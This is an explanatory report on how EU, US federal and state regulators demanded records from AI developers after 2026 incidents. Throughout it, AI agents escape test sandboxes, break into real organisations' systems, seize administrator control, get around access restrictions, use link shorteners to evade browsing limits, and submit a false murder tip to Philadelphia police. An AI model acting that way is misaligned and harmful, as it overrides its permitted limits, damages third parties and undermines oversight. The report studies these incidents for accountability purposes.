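| Monday 9 November | Tuesday 10 November | Monday 23 November | Monday 23 November |

If the Commission sent the request on Friday instead of Thursday, the developer would have four more days. Waiting until Monday would not push the deadline back any further. The rule matters more when the deadline is short, since even a 24-hour deadline does not start to run until Monday if the request arrives on a Friday.

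The Commission can probably avoid the problem by naming a calendar date. Under the 1971 rules, the company then has until the end of that day, with no extension for a weekend. A named date would also remove any doubt about when the period starts. Article 91 does not specify the starting event, and the implementing regulation defines the moment of receipt only for documents sent to the Commission, so the request itself should make the start clear.

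### When a reply counts as received

Developers must send their documents digitally and sign them with a qualified electronic signature, a secure type that EU law regulates. Under Article 14 of the implementing regulation, a file counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, even if it arrived earlier. In the example above, a developer could upload everything late on Monday 23 November and get the acknowledgement on Tuesday. Read literally, Article 14 would make that reply a day late.

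A file does not count as received if the Commission cannot open or use it, cannot verify the signature, or finds that it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". The malware rule is awkward for incident evidence, because the run logs of an agent that broke into a server may include the attack code it wrote, and a security scanner could flag that code. The Commission must tell the sender of any problem without undue delay and allow reasonable time to fix it, but a developer would still be wise to agree on a safe format before the deadline.

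The regulation also lets the Commission define how a developer should share data in real time, and for how long. The Commission may first invite the developer to suggest a method. Officials could use this to follow an ongoing search for affected organisations, where documents delivered once would soon be out of date.

### The 21-day minimum for answering preliminary findings

The Commission can request information before it opens the formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. If it then provisionally concludes that a developer broke the Act, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a response. Article 7 of the implementing regulation guarantees at least 21 days for this. A developer that received the findings on Friday 6 November would have until at least Monday 30 November. The Commission does not have to consider anything it receives after the deadline.

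The Commission originally proposed giving developers 14 days to respond to preliminary findings, as the law firm CMS noted in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final version guarantees three weeks but keeps a limit of 50 pages for the response, not counting annexes of evidence. Developers have no guaranteed time to collect requested records, which may include millions of log entries. The difference makes some sense, because the response is the company's chance to defend itself before a penalty. But much of the case will rest on records it has already handed over, possibly under a much shorter deadline.

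A developer cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings, so when it answers an earlier request, it may not know whether officials already have logs from the victim or outside researchers. This lets the Commission test how complete the answer is, and it prevents the developer from saving time by leaving out what the Commission already has.

### The requests sent in 2026

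The Commission's contact with OpenAI and Anthropic began informally. On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, officials said they were already talking to both companies, expected more information from them and would see whether to "follow up more formally", according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday and may instead be the day the news came out. The Commission asked some developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the safety requests in an interview. She said they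 did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients.

In an interview that the German news agency dpa published on 9 October as *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests. She repeated at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules.

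Accounts differ on what the AI Office asked about the escapes in those requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But in Lisbon in November, ECO reported, Virkkunen described the original requests as general questions about outside testing and monitoring, which the companies had by then answered. She said specific questions about the incidents had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic only the previous Friday, 6 November. These covered how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

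Bloomberg, relying on unnamed sources, instead reported that the Commission had approached both companies about the incidents in October. Virkkunen's account is better evidence because she was speaking on the record, within days of the event, about her own department. If she was right, the Commission sent its first specific formal questions 108 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and 78 days after Alabama issued its subpoena. It had received briefings and incident reports in the meantime, but it might have learned how incomplete they were if it had sent dated questions sooner.

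The replies arrived on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek, which also reported that each company had received two requests. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that both companies had replied, but gave no date. The 24 November date fits the November questions, which would mean that the companies took 18 days to answer them. It cannot apply to the August requests, because Virkkunen had said two weeks earlier that the AI Office was already analysing those answers.

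The Commission never published the deadlines, so nobody outside the Commission and the companies can say whether the replies were on time. Replies on 24 November would have been one day late under a 14-day deadline, unless the Commission had granted an extension, but early under a three-week deadline. Alabama published the exact hour at which OpenAI's documents were due, so the public could see when the state was entitled to complain.

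The formal proceedings that Bloomberg reported on 4 December are still only a plan, and the Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information". Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* announced an investigation in October, but the Commission had not formally opened one. Each request restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine in any later case, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

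Staffing will partly determine how quickly the Commission moves next. The AI Office has around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that far too few for the risks involved. The office had sent more than 30 requests by then, and its staff must review the answers.

### Does the Act cover models still under test?

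Article 91 lets the Commission ask only for information it needs to assess compliance with the AI Act. If the Act does not apply to a model during testing, a developer could argue that the Commission cannot demand records of the test, whatever deadline it sets. This issue affects Google as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that one of Google's Gemini models had also entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, and that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend.

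Developers have a serious argument that the Act does not cover agents that escape during testing. It applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought that nobody drafting it had imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

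Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, read the Act in the same way but argue that it leaves Europeans unprotected during research and testing. They also criticise the EU for shelving separate rules on liability for harm from AI. Their reading is somewhat credible because Benifei helped to negotiate the text and has no obvious interest in narrowing it. However, they are campaigning for new legislation, and a gap in the existing law helps their case.

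The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official described the limit slightly differently to Euronews, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official cited Hugging Face as an example, and Euronews noted that the company operates worldwide and that the breach affected customers in the EU.

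The comparison explains why the EU would want such a power, but it doesn't show that the Act grants one. Under the scope clause, the Act's coverage depends on whether a company places a model on the market, and an escaped research model can do damage in Europe even if no one has offered it for sale there.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which, as KultureGeek pointed out, requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be examining whether a company that already sells powerful models in Europe had properly assessed the risks of building and testing them, rather than regulating the test itself.

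This argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased research model that took part in the same attack, because Article 55 has a gap for models that never reach the market. Punto Informatico reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has signed the EU's code of practice. Signing makes it harder for the companies to object in public, but a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the Act.

The August questions are fairly safe from this objection because they dealt largely with outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The November questions are more open to it because they concern the escapes directly. Both companies answered them anyway, which need not prevent either from contesting the Commission's power later. If the Commission opens proceedings and imposes a fine, the companies will have a much stronger reason to ask the Court of Justice to rule on that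 power.

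## Document demands by United States agencies and states

No federal law in the United States sets a deadline for AI developers to hand over records after an incident, and bills that would create an AI regulator have not passed. Federal agencies instead use general powers that Congress wrote for subjects such as consumer protection and road safety, and state attorneys general mostly rely on their own consumer laws. Investigators have to connect the records they demand to the subject of the law they are using. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate whether a developer misled its customers about safety, but it has no general authority to investigate whether a test was too dangerous to run.

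### How a civil investigative demand works

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It gathers evidence mainly through civil investigative demands, which are compulsory orders for documents, written answers or testimony. The press often calls them subpoenas. Under section 20 of the FTC Act, the agency can issue one before it brings any case. A commissioner must sign each demand under a Commission resolution authorising that type of investigation. In November 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 for a ten-year resolution covering products that use AI. The agency could therefore send demands about the 2026 incidents without passing a new resolution.

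Each demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken. A demand for documents must also give a return date, when the response is due. The Act requires that this date allow a "reasonable period of time" to assemble the material but doesn't set a number of days, so the FTC can give one company three weeks and another three months.

The FTC's rules of practice require the recipient to meet agency staff, in person or by telephone, within 14 days of receiving the demand. The company must bring people who know how it keeps its records, including someone familiar with its electronic systems. For an AI developer, this could mean an engineer who can explain which run logs exist and how long it takes to search them. The meeting can help staff improve a badly drafted demand, since they may not know what the company calls its logs or where it stores them.

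A company that objects can file a petition to quash, a formal request that the FTC cancel or narrow the demand. It must file within 20 days of service or by the return date, whichever comes first, so the FTC can shorten the time for objections by setting an early return date. The company must hold the meeting with staff before it files, and the commissioners will consider only objections that it raised there. This discourages companies from holding back arguments at the meeting.

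The rules give the commissioners 40 days to decide the petition. During that time, the deadline is paused for the parts of the demand that the company has challenged, but the company must still answer the rest by the original date. If the petition fails, the commissioners set a new deadline for the challenged parts, so a company can gain several weeks even if it loses. The disadvantage for the company is that petitions and rulings become public, apart from any confidential details.

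The table applies these periods to a demand served on 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with FTC staff | 14 days from receipt, or before the petition is due if that is sooner | 28 October |
| Petition to quash | 20 days from service, or before the return date if that is sooner | 3 November |
| Ruling on a petition filed on the last day | 40 days from filing | Mid-December |
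| Response to the demand | Until the return date | Set in the demand |

Most companies that want more time don't need to petition. Senior FTC managers, including bureau directors, their deputies and regional office heads, can change a demand in writing. They can move the return date, drop some requests or accept a smaller sample of records. They can also extend the deadline for filing a petition and postpone the required meeting by up to 30 days. The lawyers running the case usually negotiate these changes, but a manager must approve them. Neither side has to announce an extension, so a return date can move by months without outsiders knowing.

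If a company ignores an FTC demand or refuses part of it, the agency cannot force compliance itself and must ask a federal district court to order the company to comply. The court will first consider any objections, including constitutional ones, and can punish the company for contempt if it disobeys an order. The FTC can therefore start preparing a court case on the return date, but the records may arrive much later if the company resists.

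Few companies want to fight a demand, because going to court draws attention to the investigation and irritates an agency that may be deciding whether to sue them. The commissioners have also denied most petitions, so a company usually has a better chance of getting extra time by offering staff some useful records early, such as the logs of one incident, and asking for longer to find the rest.

### Special reports under section 6(b)

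Section 6(b) of the FTC Act separately lets the agency order a company to file a special report answering written questions about its business. The FTC doesn't need to suspect the company of breaking the law. It uses these orders mainly to study how a market works, and can send the same questions to several companies at once.

In January 2024 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to learn how investments and partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers affected competition. The questions covered the terms of the deals, the rights they gave investors over a developer's decisions, and their effects on the release of new products. Each company had 45 days from receipt to respond. The FTC had no deadline for using the responses, and its staff published a report on the partnerships in January 2025.

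The orders also asked for information the companies had given any other government, including foreign ones, in inquiries into the same subjects. A similar request would be useful after an AI incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have already answered questions from the European Commission, and an American agency could set a short deadline for copies of those answers because the companies would have very little searching to do.

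The FTC used section 6(b) again in September 2025, when it asked seven providers of AI chatbots how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers. On 28 October 2026 it sent orders about personalised pricing to nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food delivery firms. Those companies also had 45 days, after which the FTC could seek compliance through a federal court, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026). The Commission chose the 45-day deadline itself, as the Act lets it set any "reasonable period" and grant more time.

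| | Civil investigative demand | Section 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | Investigate a possible violation | Study companies or a market |
| Material | Documents, written answers, testimony | Written reports and answers, often with supporting documents |
| Time to respond | Return date in each demand | Period in each order; 45 days in January 2024 and October 2026 |
| Usual result | A case, a settlement or no action | A published study, which can inform later cases |

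After an incident, a section 6(b) order would suit questions that apply to the whole industry, such as how many times each developer's agents have left a test environment. Companies' answers to identical questions would be easier to compare than the accounts they have chosen to publish. But an order cannot compel testimony, and a report written for a market study may reveal little about who saw a particular warning. The FTC chose civil investigative demands for its investigation of the 2026 incidents.

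### The FTC's investigation in 2026

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The investigation had reportedly been under way for months. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* quoted a senior official as saying that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before the Hugging Face attack made the matter more urgent. Reuters called the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents, which is true only at federal level because Alabama had issued its subpoena to OpenAI almost six weeks earlier.

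The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long. Curi's source said the demands sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands on the record but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

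The FTC requested marketing materials in its investigation of escaped agents and probably needs them to prove deception. Run logs can show that a model broke out of a test, while advertisements and public statements show what the company was telling customers about safety at the time. Internal messages could show whether staff knew those statements were wrong. A case based on unfairness would depend less on marketing, but the agency would have to show substantial injury to consumers. That may be difficult because the known victims were mostly companies and government bodies.

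Ferguson also told Reuters in September that reviews of the records showed AI systems following their instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). If he is right, a developer will find it harder to present a hack as an unforeseeable accident. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack complicates this claim, since the company's agents reached the internet without permission. Investigators would need the original instructions and the complete run logs to see how much of the attack followed from the task the company had set.

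The return dates are not public because FTC investigations are normally confidential. Section 20 requires a demand for documents to contain a return date, so OpenAI and Anthropic know theirs. Neither company is publicly known to have obtained an extension or filed a petition to quash. If the FTC served the demands on 14 October and didn't extend the petition period, it ended on 3 November at the latest. Petitions go on the public record, so the companies have probably negotiated with staff instead, although a private extension of the petition period would also explain why no petition is known. OpenAI told Axios that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*), but this doesn't indicate how much it has handed over.

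On 26 October the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify, 12 days after it had asked the company for documents. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to an FTC spokesperson, people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The spokesperson was describing testimony in the FTC's own investigation, whereas CBS News had reported that the agency could make the companies testify before Congress. The agency has not named the executives or published any dates.

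Investigators usually want the documents first, so they can ask witnesses about them and notice when an answer conflicts with the written record. If Anthropic's executives testify before the company has produced its internal messages, the FTC may have to call them back. But early testimony can also help after an incident, because a witness can tell investigators which teams were involved and where they kept their records. The agency can then narrow a 50-page demand to the relevant material.

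Anthropic disclosed more than the FTC did about the demand it had received. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and securities law requires a company doing so to describe its serious risks. Its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission described a demand for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*. The filing also revealed that four models had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Although the filing made these details public, anything Anthropic sends to the FTC could stay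 confidential for years.

The agency also planned to send a demand to the evaluator METR. On 30 September, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that demands to all three organisations were likely within weeks. Only the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly confirmed. Investigators could use METR's files to check what OpenAI produces. The files might also show how OpenAI and the researchers agreed on the limits of their study of the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer may share less if it expects every file it shares to reach the FTC. The agency would therefore do better to ask METR for specific records than for everything it holds.

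### Tesla and the road-safety regulator

The best public record of dated demands for technical evidence about AI comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA can investigate possible safety defects in any vehicle on American roads, including software defects. It has repeatedly investigated Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which use AI to steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver supervises. Unlike the FTC, NHTSA publishes many of its letters to manufacturers, and the letters give the date answers are due.

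| Subject of the request | Letter sent | Original due date | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles with Autopilot on | 31 August 2021 | 22 October 2021 | 52 days |
| Whether a recall had fixed Autopilot's driver monitoring | Early May 2024 | 1 July 2024 | About eight weeks |
| Plans for driverless taxis in Austin, Texas | 8 May 2025 | 19 June 2025 | 42 days |
| Traffic violations with Full Self-Driving on | 3 December 2025 | 19 January 2026 | 47 days |

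These periods are much longer than the 25 days that Alabama gave OpenAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Alabama, because NHTSA often asks for data on every affected vehicle and every known complaint or crash, and millions of vehicles may be involved. But NHTSA has decades of experience with such requests, and manufacturers know what tables it expects and have staff to fill them in. An AI developer answering its first demand about escaped agents has no such routine, which suggests that six to eight weeks would be a reasonable deadline for a complete answer. Handing over a single set of existing run logs should take far less time.

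NHTSA can extend a deadline, as it did for its December 2025 letter to Tesla. In October 2025 it had opened an investigation, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, into reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Before the January due date, Tesla asked for more time, saying it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could get through about 300 a day. It also pointed to other NHTSA requests due around the same time. NHTSA gave it five more weeks, until 23 February 2026, 82 days after the letter.

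At 300 records a day, 8,313 records take 28 working days, or between five and six weeks, so the extension closely matched the workload Tesla described. The request was persuasive because the agency could check the arithmetic. But the daily rate depended on how many reviewers Tesla assigned, and a company of its size could presumably have assigned more. A regulator that accepts a company's own processing speed lets the company set the length of its extension. The regulator can instead ask how many people are doing the review and how long it would take with twice as many.

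NHTSA's standard letters normally require a manufacturer to request an extension at least five business days before the due date. Even if the agency grants it, the manufacturer must send whatever it already has by the original date. The FTC can negotiate this kind of partial delivery case by case, but its rules don't require it. A similar requirement for AI incidents would let investigators start on the run logs while the developer was still searching for related cases.

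NHTSA asked Tesla how it would make its driverless taxis safe, including in fog, bright sunlight and other conditions that reduce visibility. It timed the questions so that the answers were due on 19 June 2025, before the service began, and Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin on 22 June. Three days gave the agency hardly any time to read a long technical response, and the law doesn't require a manufacturer to wait for NHTSA's approval before starting such a service. An early deadline can help a regulator prevent harm only if the regulator has time to study the answers and some power to intervene.

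In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with crash-reporting deadlines. A standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving within one or five days, and the agency had found that many of Tesla's reports arrived several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed. Regulators can only catch this kind of delay if they can compare a report with records that show when the company first received the data. California's emergency office would have the same difficulty with a late report under SB 53.

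NHTSA can impose civil penalties on manufacturers that fail to answer its letters, which state the maximum penalty. It cannot send a similar letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, because its authority covers only motor vehicles and their equipment. The FTC has authority over far more companies but has much less expertise in any one technology, and its staff may have to learn what an agent's run log contains during the investigation in which they demand one.

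### Demands by state attorneys general

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can generally demand documents when investigating a possible violation. One elected official can usually approve such a demand, while the FTC needs a commission resolution. This helps explain why Alabama moved faster than the federal government. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena 30 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC sent its demands 85 days after the disclosure, a full month after Alabama's deadline had passed.

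Alabama's subpoena is the best documented state demand about an AI incident because the state published the whole text. OpenAI could easily answer several of the sixteen requests quickly because they concern events it had already investigated. Others, such as the request for all materials on an unreleased model, have no obvious limit. Setting the same due date for every request gave OpenAI a good reason to miss it for some of them. The state would have been in a stronger position if it had demanded the records of the July attack by 14 September and allowed longer for the rest.

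Because Marshall was relying on a consumer protection law, OpenAI could also object that some internal research records have nothing to do with what it sold in Alabama. State investigators can answer that they cannot tell whether a safety claim was false without seeing the tests behind it. This is a fair argument for demanding records of the tests that OpenAI relied on in public, but a weaker one for demanding every document about a model that no customer has used.

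The FTC's rules require a company to meet with agency staff in the first two weeks, but Alabama and OpenAI were apparently still negotiating after the due date. Outsiders could not tell whether the state had agreed to a delay. If talks fail, an attorney general, like the FTC, generally has to ask a court to enforce the demand. A state may also have to show that its courts have authority over a company based elsewhere, although OpenAI would struggle to argue that it does no business in Alabama.

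Each of the fifteen attorneys general who signed the August letter to OpenAI could send a separate subpoena with its own definitions and due date. States often avoid this by investigating together and sharing one set of documents, which saves the company work and gives smaller offices access to evidence they couldn't analyse alone. But the states must agree on what to ask, so one that wants answers quickly may prefer to act by itself, as Alabama did.

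### California's powers beyond the incident report

SB 53 does not give California the power to demand documents after an incident. Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services cannot order a developer to produce run logs, answer further questions or provide access to a model. If a report is vague, the office can ask for more information, but the developer can decline, unlike with a formal request from the European AI Office about a model.

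California Attorney General Rob Bonta can sue to enforce SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. He could hardly prove a statement false without internal records showing what the company knew, but he must get those records under other laws. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments issue subpoenas in investigations within their responsibilities, and Bonta could use that power even if an incident fell outside SB 53's narrow definition. His subpoena to OpenAI must have rested on general authority of this kind.

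Bonta gained another way to get records when California sued OpenAI on 16 November, because each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. If the case stays in California's state courts, the state can send its first demand ten days after serving the lawsuit on OpenAI, and by law the company then normally has 30 days to respond. Its response may include objections, and it can ask the judge for more time. Even so, neither SB 53 nor the FTC Act sets such a deadline for responding to an investigator who has not yet sued.

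## The work of producing AI incident records by a fixed date

When a developer receives a demand for records, its engineers must find the test runs or customer sessions it covers, establish which model and settings each one used, and collect the logs. Reviewers then read the logs and remove personal data and secrets. If the regulator has asked why the incident happened, researchers must work out an answer. Finally, somebody has to sign the reply. Any of these steps can take an afternoon or several months, and the developer often can't tell which when the demand arrives.

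A company usually already has the run logs, test settings, staff messages and risk assessments when a demand arrives, so it only has to find and copy them. Explaining the cause of an incident, rerunning it or counting similar cases takes new work. For example, a company can answer the European Commission's November question about the number of incidents only by searching for them, and a second search may give a different number.

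Anthropic has published dates and figures about its own incidents that show how long parts of this work take. It was acting voluntarily, so it could choose what to look for and when to stop.

### Finding the relevant runs

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found six problematic runs, which made up three break-ins by Claude during hacking exercises.

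Staff started the work on Thursday 23 July, found signs of internet access and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. They had identified the three incidents by Friday. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by the time it published hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they couldn't have told a regulator what to ask for.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. To find them quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search the files. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that this search had missed the logs of another set of runs with internet access. Staff came across these logs in August while assembling files for the evaluator METR. They contained a fourth incident, the January 2026 administrator takeover by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic later described in its share-sale filing.

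Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude examined those more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the review began |
|---|---|---|
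| 23 July | Review begins | 0 |
| 24 July | Staff identify three incidents | 1 |
| 27 July | Anthropic sends notices to its outside evaluator and the affected organisations | 4 |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account | 7 |
| August | Staff find the missed transcripts | 9 to 39 |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident and a study of causes | 48 |
| 10 September | Anthropic corrects two details | 49 |

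How long such a search takes depends on where the developer guesses incidents could have happened, and Anthropic's guess in July was too narrow. If a regulator had demanded every transcript in which a model had internet access by the end of July, Anthropic could have met the deadline by handing over an incomplete set that it believed was complete.

### How long people need to read the flagged runs

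Once a search has flagged some runs, people have to read them. A simple formula estimates the time:

working days = runs flagged × hours per run ÷ reviewer hours per day

Suppose a search flags 1% of 141,006 runs, each flagged run takes half an hour to read, and 20 reviewers each read for six hours a day. The number of runs comes from Anthropic, and the other figures are illustrative. The reviewers would have about 1,410 runs to read, which would take 705 hours. At 120 hours of reading a day, they would finish in about six working days.

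| Share of runs flagged | Runs to read | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6 |
| 5% | 7,050 | 29 |
| 10% | 14,101 | 59 |
| 100% | 141,006 | 588 |

Alabama's 25-day deadline gave OpenAI fifteen full working days, excluding weekends and Labor Day. A team of this size could read 1% of the runs in that time but not 5%, and nobody knows what share a search will flag until the search is finished.

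Half an hour per run may also be far too little. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about ten hours or more, and one had more than 2,000 actions. At four hours per run, reading 1% of the runs would take 47 working days. More reviewers would shorten the review, but they need to know enough about hacking to tell a permitted attack on a practice target from an attack on a real company.

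The formula estimates only how long it takes to read what the search found. Anthropic eventually found seven problematic runs across the four incidents. If a search had a 90% chance of catching each run, independently of the others, it would have about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of catching all seven. The team could finish in six days and still have about a 52% chance of having missed at least one.

If a missed run was found later, the company might lower its threshold and flag 3% of the runs instead of 1%. Reading the extra runs would take almost 12 more working days. A lower threshold probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the transcripts it missed seem to have been outside the 141,006 it searched.

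### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A developer may also miss an incident because it's looking for something more dramatic. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real murder through a Philadelphia police website for unsolved cases. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

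Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the automated process that had produced it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Almost all of it passed before Anthropic discovered the tip.

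The police already had a copy of the tip but were unaware of it until Anthropic contacted them and they found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude had left the name and contact fields blank. The police therefore had no obvious way to connect the message with an AI company, but they could find it easily once they knew what to look for.

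Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests, so there was no reason for it to include a model practising on ordinary websites. The search of 481 million transcripts was much broader, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it included the Philadelphia run. Signs of internet access would have done little to identify this case, because the model was supposed to be on the internet. Anthropic was also looking for incidents about as severe as the break-ins, and one false form would almost certainly not have been that severe.

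If a regulator had asked Anthropic in August for every case in which Claude had sent false information to a public body, the company could have truthfully said it knew of none. With a short deadline, the regulator would have received that same answer sooner.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip and cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, got around access restrictions, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. The company considered the real-world impact minimal but said it had left out some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also said further analysis might change its view. The impact in Philadelphia was small, but partly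 because the website treated the tip as spam. An investigator would want the full log to judge what might have happened if it had not.

### Identifying the model and its settings

A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough for an investigation. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through development) of Claude Opus 4.6. Another involved an internal research model that the company didn't plan to release. Engineers can identify the right version in minutes if they label and keep each one, but if they have overwritten it, they may have only a later version.

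Settings are harder to produce because the written plan may describe them incorrectly. In all four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A developer that sent only those instructions would mislead investigators about the test. Investigators would also need the network configuration from the day of the run, which engineers may have changed several times since.

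Investigators who want to test the model themselves may ask for its weights. Moving the weights is dangerous because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's supervision. For example, the filters that block hacking requests to Claude are separate from its weights, so a stolen copy would lack them. A government office that received weights from several developers would also be an attractive target for spies.

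A safer method is to leave the model on the developer's computers and let investigators send it instructions. In July Anthropic was discussing this kind of access with METR, along with access to all the transcripts. The developer can also calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that investigators can check which version they're using. But engineers need time to set up secure accounts, provide enough computing power and, for an old version, get it running again.

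### Logs that expire or belong to someone else

Companies delete logs on a schedule to save storage and protect privacy. OpenAI, for example, normally removes a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. Many companies keep technical logs for only 30 or 90 days, which is often long enough to fix a fault but not to investigate an incident that nobody noticed at the time.

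Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, in August, and the Philadelphia tip after 72 days. A 30-day retention limit would have erased both records before anyone looked for them, and a 90-day limit would have erased the January one. Anthropic could review its old cybersecurity tests because it generally stores the logs of benchmark runs. Logs of internal tests contain far fewer private conversations than customer logs, so developers have less reason to delete them early. A preservation order can suspend deletion only for records the company still has when the order arrives.

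Other organisations may hold part of the evidence. Irregular, an outside evaluator, built the test environments for all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic accepted that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and Irregular began its own investigation. Anthropic's transcripts could show what Claude tried to do, but an investigator might need Irregular's files to find out how the connection came to be open and for how long.

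An FTC demand covers documents in a company's "possession, custody, or control", which can include files held by a contractor, such as an outside evaluator, if the company has a right to obtain them. A developer's right to an evaluator's files depends on their contract, which the two may have written without an investigation in mind. If the evaluator refuses or responds slowly, the developer may have to report by the deadline that part of the record is missing.

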